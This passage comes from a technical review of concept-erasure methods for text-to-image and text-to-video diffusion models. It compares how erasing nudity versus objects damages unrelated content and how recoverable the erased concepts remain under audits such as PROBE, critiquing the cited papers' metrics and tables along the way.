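| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

STEREO and AdvUnlearn did much more damage to people than to fresh water, but ESD did slightly more damage to fresh water, so the type of concept alone doesn't determine the loss. With MACE, another method in the study, erasing Van Gogh's style did by far the most damage. Stars scored 0.05 afterward, while people scored 0.95 after MACE erased nudity.

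A high score can also mean that a method barely worked. A method called AGE scored 0.95 for fresh water when erasing tench, a fish, and 0.79 for people when erasing nudity. But tench still appeared in 63.8% of images and nudity in only 0.2%, so AGE had changed the model much less when erasing the fish. The difference in scores is therefore not clear evidence that more is lost when nudity is removed.

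STEREO's low score for people, 0.11, overstates how often they vanished, because the judges still found people in many of its images, though degraded and barely recognisable. AdvUnlearn's low score depends on the scoring network. When Kim, Lee and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar network, SigLIP, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.80, the highest of all and above the unmodified model's 0.47. They nevertheless write that the order of the methods stays consistent and that AdvUnlearn remains among the weakest, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.26 across the 11 models they rescored. The CLIP scores are more credible because they agree with the human counts, but small differences between methods mean little.

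Each target also has only one benign concept. For the tench it is fresh water, which is part of the fish's setting, so the score doesn't show whether the model can still generate other fish. For nudity it is "person", which is so broad that a model able to generate only people in heavy coats might still score well.

ReCARE protects a whole list of words during training. It finds words that match images of the target, groups them, and measures how much of each word's vector e lies outside the target's direction c:

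r = ‖e − (e · c)c‖

If the vectors have length 1, a word with a similarity of 0.9 to the target gets r = 0.44, and one with a similarity of 0.3 gets r = 0.95. ReCARE discards the group of words with the lowest average r as too close to the target and the group with the highest as irrelevant, then removes individual words that still resemble the target. For nudity, Kim, Lee and colleagues consider words such as "body" too close to protect. The method may therefore preserve people in general but leave swimmers, dancers and medical images unprotected. *Beyond Text Prompts* checks some of these closer concepts. In its examples, the model can still generate yoga and showering after nudity is removed, but a few chosen examples aren't enough to establish how often that happens.

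### When the whole person disappears

*Concept Acupuncturist*, which suppresses nudity features in one block of an image generator, sometimes removed the entire person when given a prompt for nudity. With adversarial prompts, it more often produced a clothed person. People remained in images from ordinary prompts, so the model could still generate them.

According to the paper, strong suppression makes the loss more likely. The method also doesn't steer the model toward a replacement such as "clothed", so the model may avoid nudity by leaving the person out.

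The earlier two-number example shows how strength can have this effect. A naked person's activation is (1.6, 0.8), and removing everything along the nudity direction, (0.6, 0.8), leaves (0.64, −0.48). Subtracting twice as much gives (−0.32, −1.76), which makes the component along the nudity direction negative. Replacing the activation with the clothed person's, (1, 0), would remove the nudity and keep the person intact.

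*Concept Acupuncturist* removed the parachute canopy's shape from many images but left scraps of fabric. The removal was incomplete, which is a different problem from losing the person as a side effect of removing nudity.

Measurements in *Concept Acupuncturist* also suggest that removing nudity affects other content more than removing an object does. The paper compares images from the edited and original models on prompts without the target, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is 0 when two sets of images have the same statistics. It tests five methods, each in four settings: SDXL-Turbo with one step, SDXL-Turbo with four steps, SDXL, and Stable Diffusion 1.4. In 19 of these 20 cases, FID was higher after removing nudity than after removing either churches or parachutes. For the paper's own method on SDXL-Turbo with one step, FID was 36.0 for nudity, 20.0 for churches and 21.8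 for parachutes.

But the harmless prompts are apparently matched to the target prompts only for nudity, so there they test the concepts closest to it. The harmless prompts for churches and parachutes describe unrelated scenes, which an edit should disturb less. Even ESD with one step, which hardly changed SDXL-Turbo, had a larger distance for nudity (0.69) than for churches (0.22) or parachutes (0.38). The choice of prompts could therefore produce much of the gap.

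### Damage in video

Removing nudity from a video model can damage content unrelated to bodies. *EraseSAE* tested this using VBench, a set of tests for video generators. Its object-class score measures whether a video shows the object named in the prompt. The table gives the scores for each method after erasing nudity.

| Method | CogVideoX-5B | HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 79.91 | 83.88 |
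| Negative prompting | 75.68 | 87.59 |
| SAFREE | 45.19 | 71.47 |
| VideoEraser | 73.86 | – |
| T2VUnlearning | 51.98 | 77.33 |
| EraseSAE | 77.80 | 80.61 |

How much ordinary content disappears with nudity depends heavily on the method and the model. On CogVideoX-5B, SAFREE lost 43% of the original score and T2VUnlearning lost 35%, while EraseSAE, which confines its edit to the region where it detects nudity, lost 3%. On HunyuanVideo, SAFREE and T2VUnlearning lost much less (15% and 8%), and EraseSAE lost about the same (4%). The *EraseSAE* paper did not test erasing objects, so its results don't show whether erasing a parachute would have removed less ordinary content.

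Its other scores are weaker measures of lost content. Subject consistency, which measures whether the subject looks the same from frame to frame, stayed between 93.6 and 96.5 for every method on CogVideoX-5B. A video can score well even if it consistently shows the wrong subject. Structural similarity compares the edited video with the original pixel by pixel. It was 47.0 for negative prompting, which lowered the nudity rate by only half a percentage point. A low value can mean that the model drew a different but equally good scene.

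Xie and colleagues erased both kinds of concept from the same video models. The next table shows how much overall consistency, the similarity between a video and its original prompt, fell in their tests.

| Method | Wan2.2-5B, objects | Wan2.2-5B, nudity | CogVideoX-2B, objects | CogVideoX-2B, nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 11% | 6% | 21% | 2% |
| T2VUnlearning | 23% | 6% | 28% | 7% |
| CLEAR | 24% | 24% | 29% | 9% |

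In these comparisons, removing nudity never causes a greater loss than removing an object. With CLEAR on Wan, consistency fell from 0.2490 to 0.1896 for objects and from 0.2312 to 0.1754 for nudity, a drop of about 24% in both cases. However, successful removal itself lowers this score, especially when the target is the main subject of the prompt, as an object often is.

The equal falls for CLEAR on Wan may therefore have different causes. If losing the target explains more of the fall for objects than for nudity, more of the fall for nudity comes from damage to content that CLEAR should have kept. On CogVideoX, the fall for nudity is only 9%, so there can be little such damage. Counting the people in the videos before and after erasure would test this directly, but Xie and colleagues don't report such a count.

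### Separating close neighbours

One way to limit the damage is to learn features that distinguish the target from its closest neighbours. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, add a contrastive loss to the training of a sparse autoencoder. Each image gets a vector u of length 1 that summarises its features in the regions that attend most to the concept's words. For two images i and j of the same concept, the loss is

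−log [exp(uᵢ · uⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · uₖ / τ)]

where the sum covers all images in the batch except i, and τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.1, the similarity between two images of naked men is 0.9, and the only other image shows a naked woman and has a similarity of 0.8 to the first. The loss is 0.31. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.0003.

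Kim, Jung and colleagues tested the erasure method SAEParate by erasing "naked woman" and "naked man" separately from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used NudeNet, a nudity detector, to count exposed breasts and genitals for each sex in images generated from sexual prompts.

| Model | Female detections | Male detections |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 340 | 14 |
| SAEParate, erasing "naked woman" | 89 | 14 |
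| SAEParate, erasing "naked man" | 266 | 0 |
| SAeUron, erasing "naked woman" | 253 | 19 |
| SAeUron, erasing "naked man" | 242 | 15 |

SAEParate separated male from female nudity much better than SAeUron, which uses an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But the unmodified model produced only 14 male detections, too few for a reliable test. Erasing "naked man" removed all 14, along with 74 female detections that it should have kept. The test also doesn't count clothed people. Images generated from captions of everyday photographs matched those captions almost as well as before, which suggests that the broader damage was small.

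A comparable test with dogs suggests that an object can be as entangled with similar concepts as nudity is. SAEParate removed golden retrievers completely, while a classifier still recognised 77.2% of the images of 13 other breeds. SAeUron left 25% of the retrievers, yet the classifier recognised only 33.1% of the images of other breeds. SAEParate's 77.2% is close to the 78.2% of female detections that remained after it erased "naked man". The two percentages measure different things, but in both cases the edit also removed roughly a fifth of a very similar concept.

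Better separation made the autoencoder less accurate. It failed to reproduce 21.7% of the variation in the activations, up from 17.2%. Methods that pass the reconstruction back to the generator pass on these errors too.

### Replacing instead of subtracting

Replacing the target concept with another gives the model something to draw in its place. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) trains an image generator to treat "naked" as "clothed". On prompts that explicitly asked for nudity, a CLIP-based classifier no longer detected any nudity in the images. The same method turned "man" into "dog", so the substitute doesn't need to resemble the target. A developer who wants to keep the person in the image has to choose a substitute that includes one.

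*UnHype* (2026) uses a second network to generate weight changes for an image model. Its suppression sometimes responded to individual words more than to their context, which the paper gives as a reason for mapping the target to another concept. A method with this weakness might react to "naked" in a prompt about a naked flame.

Replacement also worked better than subtraction in *EraseSAE*, which compared the two on video. Guiding the affected region towards a safe prompt removed far more nudity than subtracting features did, and it kept the video slightly closer to the original, with a structural similarity of 65.69 compared with 62.31.

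Subtraction can also damage a picture by producing activations that never occur in the generator's normal use. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* recorded the denoiser's activations before and after such edits to ordinary objects. With typical multipliers, the edited activations spread over a wider range than normal. When horses were the target, strong edits caused severe visual artifacts, and weaker ones left the horses recognisable. CLEAR, with its strength of 10, also pushes features far below zero, but in the text encoder, which this study didn't test.

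The study's alternative, patch embedding replacement, uses the sparse features only to find the target. It then overwrites each affected patch with a randomly chosen patch from elsewhere in the same image:

x̃ₚ = x_q, where p is a patch with the target and q is a patch without it

A horse in a field is thus replaced by grass or sky, and the denoiser itself produced every activation. On a benchmark of 20 object classes, the method averaged 95.33% across three scores for removing the target, keeping other objects and keeping artistic styles. That was 3.82 percentage points better than the best earlier method based on sparse autoencoders.

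Replacing the target with random patches suits objects better than nudity. Grass is a plausible replacement for a horse, but patches of wall or bedsheet in place of bare skin would leave a hole in the person. In a close-up, the target might cover every patch, and the method then uses random noise instead. The study also reports promising results for sexual content, but its main experiments are on objects.

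## Does an erased concept remain recoverable, and does that differ by kind?

An edited model that no longer shows nudity in its videos may still be able to generate it. The generation rate measures how often the concept appears in response to ordinary prompts, so a low rate can mean either that the model has lost the concept or that the edit only keeps it out of the output.

Concepts erased with negative prompting, SAFREE or CLEAR remain recoverable because these methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who can remove the step they add gets the original model back. It is an open question whether concepts remain recoverable after methods that change the weights, such as ESD and UCE, or after T2VUnlearning if the developer permanently merges its adapters into the model.

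Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two things an edit might do. It might steer the model away from churches whenever a prompt mentions one, leaving its ability to generate them intact, or it might make pictures of churches unlikely whatever the input. They tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. After UCE, a classifier recognised the target in 4.4% of images from ordinary prompts, but in 71.2% when the researchers searched for inputs that would bring it back. After gradient ascent, which trains the model directly against the target, the figure was 0.6% in both tests. Gradient ascent also did far more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in only 52.2% of images, compared with 75.0% after UCE.

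Different tests can give different results for the same model. RECE, a successor to UCE, still produced the erased concept in 7.2% of images under one adversarial attack and 58.2% under another. STEREO produced it in 3.7% under the first attack, but in 21.2% when the original model started the image and the edited model finished it. The original model may have added some of the concept in that test, so the 21.2% is weaker evidence that the edited model retains it.

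### The PROBE audit

In *PROBE*, published in March 2026, Xie and colleagues audited text-to-video models in this way. They froze the weights of each erased model and tested whether it could still produce the target concept. The table gives their results for CogVideoX-2B. The unmodified model showed objects in 56.23% of frames and nudity in 56.14%.

| Method | Objects, erased | Objects, after audit | Nudity, erased | Nudity, after audit |
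|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompting | 25.03% | 35.00% | 42.82% | 56.16% |
| SAFREE | 14.51% | 19.50% | 35.16% | 56.16% |
| T2VUnlearning | 7.44% | 10.32% | 19.63% | 28.90% |

With T2VUnlearning, objects returned to 18% of their original rate and nudity to 51%. Objects returned to 62% of their original rate with negative prompting and 35% with SAFREE, while nudity returned to its original rate with both.

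Much of this gap existed before the audit. T2VUnlearning had left 13% of the original object rate and 35% of the original nudity rate. The audit then multiplied the object rate by 1.39 and the nudity rate by 1.47, which is nearly the same. The difference looks larger if we ask how much of what the method had removed came back:

(rate after audit − erased rate) / (original rate − erased rate)

This gives 6% for objects and 25% for nudity. Nudity was clearly less thoroughly erased, but whether it was also easier to recover depends on how one counts recovery.

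The full recovery of nudity under SAFREE is doubtful. The published rates fit a test of 4,900 frames, in which 56.16% is 2,752 frames, one more than the unmodified model's 2,751. It would be a remarkable coincidence for two different methods to produce that same number. NudeNet's counts of body parts also suggest a smaller recovery. Excluding armpits, bellies and feet, it detected 1,954 body parts in the unmodified model's videos, 2,006 after the audit of negative prompting, and only 1,450 after the audit of SAFREE. For T2VUnlearning the count was 980, or 50% of the original, close to the 51% measured by frames.

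Xie and colleagues audited T2VUnlearning for nudity on three other models. They ran two versions of the audit on HunyuanVideo, and the table shows the result from the version that recovered more.

| Model | Original | Erased | After audit | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56.14% | 19.63% | 28.90% | 51% |
| Wan2.2-5B | 67.28% | 18.64% | 31.28% | 46% |
| HunyuanVideo | 78.61% | 16.67% | 27.78% | 35% |
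| CogVideoX-5B | 56.08% | 11.12% | 12.40% | 22% |

Nudity barely recovered on CogVideoX-5B, where its 22% is close to the 18% for objects on the smaller CogVideoX-2B. The paper reports object audits only for CogVideoX-2B, so the evidence for a gap between sensitive concepts and objects comes from that model alone.

### Is the comparison fair?

The object figures depend heavily on the detection rule. The 18% comes from the strict top-1 rule. Under the looser top-5 rule, T2VUnlearning left 37% of the original object rate before the audit, much nearer to nudity's 51%, and the audit raised the rate only from 26.41% to 26.56%.

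Human judges saw no recovery of objects under T2VUnlearning either. Their average rating for object presence was 1.340 for the unmodified model, 0.695 after erasure and 0.515 after the audit. Under negative prompting, the rating fell from 1.215 to 0.835, although the top-1 rate had risen by ten percentage points. For nudity, the judges and the detector agree in at least one clear case, Wan2.2-5B with SAFREE, where the rating rose from 0.700 to 1.270, slightly above the unmodified model's 1.250.

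Averaging the objects also hides how much they differ. Under T2VUnlearning, chain saws and garbage trucks stayed at zero, while parachutes rose from 8.82% to 16.76%, which is 24% of their original rate. Tench and English springers both reached 63% of theirs. Nudity's 51% lies within that range. The springer figure means little because the unmodified model showed the dog in only about 36 frames.

Xie and colleagues used five times as many reference videos for nudity as for each object, and clips of 49 frames instead of 17. The extra videos probably don't explain the gap in recovery. When the researchers varied the number of videos for nudity, the rate after the audit stayed between 23.47% and 28.90%, and even the lowest figure is 42% of the original rate. They did not test the effect of clip length.

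Under all three methods, nudity returned less on the adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts than on the main prompts. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, it returned to 38% of its original rate under T2VUnlearning, 73% under negative prompting and 89% under SAFREE.

Both *PROBE* and the CLEAR experiments on objects and nudity also used a single random seed, which fixes the noise that generation starts from. In a test of image generators, *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) took prompts that had produced no nudity with one seed and reran them with 20 others. Nudity appeared in 4% to 25% of the images, depending on the erasure method. An average over many prompts may still be roughly right with one seed, but a prompt that doesn't produce the erased concept with that seed may produce it with another.

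Some of what the audit recovers may come from its reference videos, which show the target, so Xie and colleagues go too far in arguing that all of it must already have been in the model because the weights are frozen. Auditing a model that had never been trained on the target would show how much the videos contribute. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that failure to recover a concept does not prove that it is gone.

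Unlike nudity, celebrity identities largely stayed erased under the audit, which tested them only with T2VUnlearning. On CogVideoX-2B, erasure lowered face similarity for Donald Trump from 0.650 to 0.262, and the audit raised it only to 0.297. On CogVideoX-5B, erasure lowered it from 0.623 to 0.123, and it fell further to −0.007 after the audit. Barack Obama's scores rose slightly after the audit on both models, but human ratings of identity fell on both. Faces are also sensitive concepts, so sensitivity alone does not explain why the audit could recover nudity.

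### Patterns over time

Xie and colleagues also plotted how strongly the target appeared at each frame, averaged over clips. They call it temporal re-emergence when a concept seems suppressed at one point in a clip and returns at another. With negative prompting and SAFREE, the parachute flickered even before the audit, and afterwards its curve had isolated peaks, for example at frames 3, 9 and 11. With T2VUnlearning, the parachute curve stayed flat and close to zero. Nudity appeared at a steady level across the clip, though it rose slightly under negative prompting and SAFREE. The identity curves were flat and stayed close to their pre-audit levels.

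A generation rate averaged over frames can't distinguish a concept that appears briefly in every clip from one that fills a few clips. Suppose a method is tested on 100 clips of 17 frames each. If a parachute appears in two frames of every clip, the rate is about 12%. The rate is also 12% if the parachute appears in every frame of 12 clips and in none of the other 88.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, a method for erasing several concepts from a video model at once, propose a measure for such flashes. For a clip with detection scores s_f, the reactivation gap is

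gap = max s_f − mean s_f

A score of 0.9 in two of 17 frames and 0 in the rest gives a mean of 0.11 and a gap between peak and mean of 0.79, while a steady score of 0.11 gives the same mean and no gap. Disabling the part of the method that adjusts the edit from frame to frame slightly improved the mean score for objects, from 4.9 to 4.2, but tripled the gap, from 2.7 to 8.5. The average peak, which is the mean plus the gap, therefore rose from 7.6 to 12.7, even though the mean, the usual measure, improved. The frame average in *CleanVideo* also understates leaks. It is 1.4% for objects on CogVideoX-2B, but at least 8% of clips failed the any-frame test on every model.

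The parachute curve spikes while the nudity curve stays steady, and this may be partly due to the scoring. In *PROBE*, a parachute frame gets the classifier's confidence if "parachute" is its top prediction and zero otherwise, so a small change in the picture can drop the score from 0.4 to zero. A nudity frame gets NudeNet's highest detection probability, with no such cutoff. The parachute curve also appears to average 20 clips and the nudity curve 100, which would make random variation about 2.2 times larger in the parachute curve.

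Nudity scores do trend upward across frames, but only slightly if the reported variance is right. Under negative prompting, the mean score was 0.257 and the variance across frames was 0.0001. A linear rise with that variance would total only about 0.035 from the first frame to the last, so the result is better described as steady leakage than as progressive return.

The flat curves for identities may reflect the erasure method, because T2VUnlearning was the only method audited for faces and it also gave a flat curve for parachutes.

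### What "intervention depth" means in the audit

In *PROBE*, Xie and colleagues conclude that resistance to recovery increases with "intervention depth", by which they mean the level at which a method intervenes. Negative prompting acts on the input, SAFREE on the activations and T2VUnlearning on the weights. The term does not refer to layer position, as readers of the CLEAR paper might assume, so the result provides no evidence that an edit at block 18 of the text encoder is harder to undo than one at block 6.

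The evidence is thin even for levels of intervention, because there is only one method at each level. SAFREE also fits its category loosely, since much of its edit changes the vectors that the text encoder outputs. The three methods rank in the same order by how well they resist recovery and by how much they removed initially, so T2VUnlearning may resist recovery better only because it is a stronger edit.

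### Recovery in image generators

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, compared kinds of concept more broadly. They audited six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by inserting signals taken from the original model's activations into the edited model. They tried two rules for choosing where to insert the signals, and counted a combination of method and concept as recovered if either rule worked. They recovered 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of 39 for artists' styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

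Objects and nudity were about equally recoverable. With the more successful rule, the target appeared in 68% of images for objects and 66% for nudity, compared with 100% and 91% in the original model. Relative to the original model, nudity recovered slightly more, but the difference was much smaller than in *PROBE*.

The ranking of concept kinds by recovery rate changed with the type of signal. When Shi and colleagues chose features by the importance score from SAeUron, the rates were 62% for objects and 21% for nudity. When they added the average difference between prompts with and without the target, both were about 20%, and styles had the highest rate at 37%. How recoverable a kind of concept appears evidently depends on the audit as well as the model.

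Caution is warranted with these rates, partly because only five cases involve nudity. The signals also carry information about the target and, in a control, could make it appear when the prompt didn't mention it, so Shi and colleagues leave open how much the edited models had retained. In a new test on cats after UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images (15%), compared with 76% in the main experiment.

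*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) reports that concepts remained recoverable from the denoiser's internal representations even after erasure with methods designed to resist adversarial prompts, and that the problem grew with the number of concepts erased.

### CLEAR and indirect prompts

The *PROBE* audit did not include CLEAR, and the CLEAR paper reports no comparable audit. Since CLEAR doesn't change the model's weights, an audit could only show how hard it is to bypass the edit while it is active.

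The closest evidence is a test on Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts evoke nudity without naming it. On Wan2.2-5B, Xie and colleagues found that CLEAR reduced the nudity rate from 69.6% to 25.6%, leaving 37% of the original rate, compared with 16% on explicit prompts. On CogVideoX-2B, the rate fell only from 31.8% to 22.2%, leaving 70%, compared with 26% on explicit prompts.

They call weaker suppression on such prompts natural and take the remaining reduction as a sign that CLEAR acts on the concept rather than just on particular words. That reading is fair for Wan, but the edit also did more damage on these prompts than on explicit ones. Overall consistency fell by 45% on Wan and 26% on CogVideoX, compared with 24% and 9% on explicit prompts. Some of the reduction in nudity may therefore come from the videos no longer showing the prompted scene.

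On CogVideoX-2B, CLEAR does worse than the older methods. In *PROBE*, before any audit, Xie and colleagues measured residual shares on Ring-A-Bell of 61% for negative prompting, 48% for SAFREE and 31% for T2VUnlearning, all lower than CLEAR's 70%. The unmodified model scored 36.45% in *PROBE* and 31.8% in the CLEAR paper, so the two tests must have differed, but hardly by enough to reverse the comparison with T2VUnlearning.

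There is no matching test for objects. A prompt about a skydiver drifting down under a wide nylon canopy describes a parachute without using the word. An edit at block 6, where the vectors may still largely reflect individual words, could well fail to erase the parachute.
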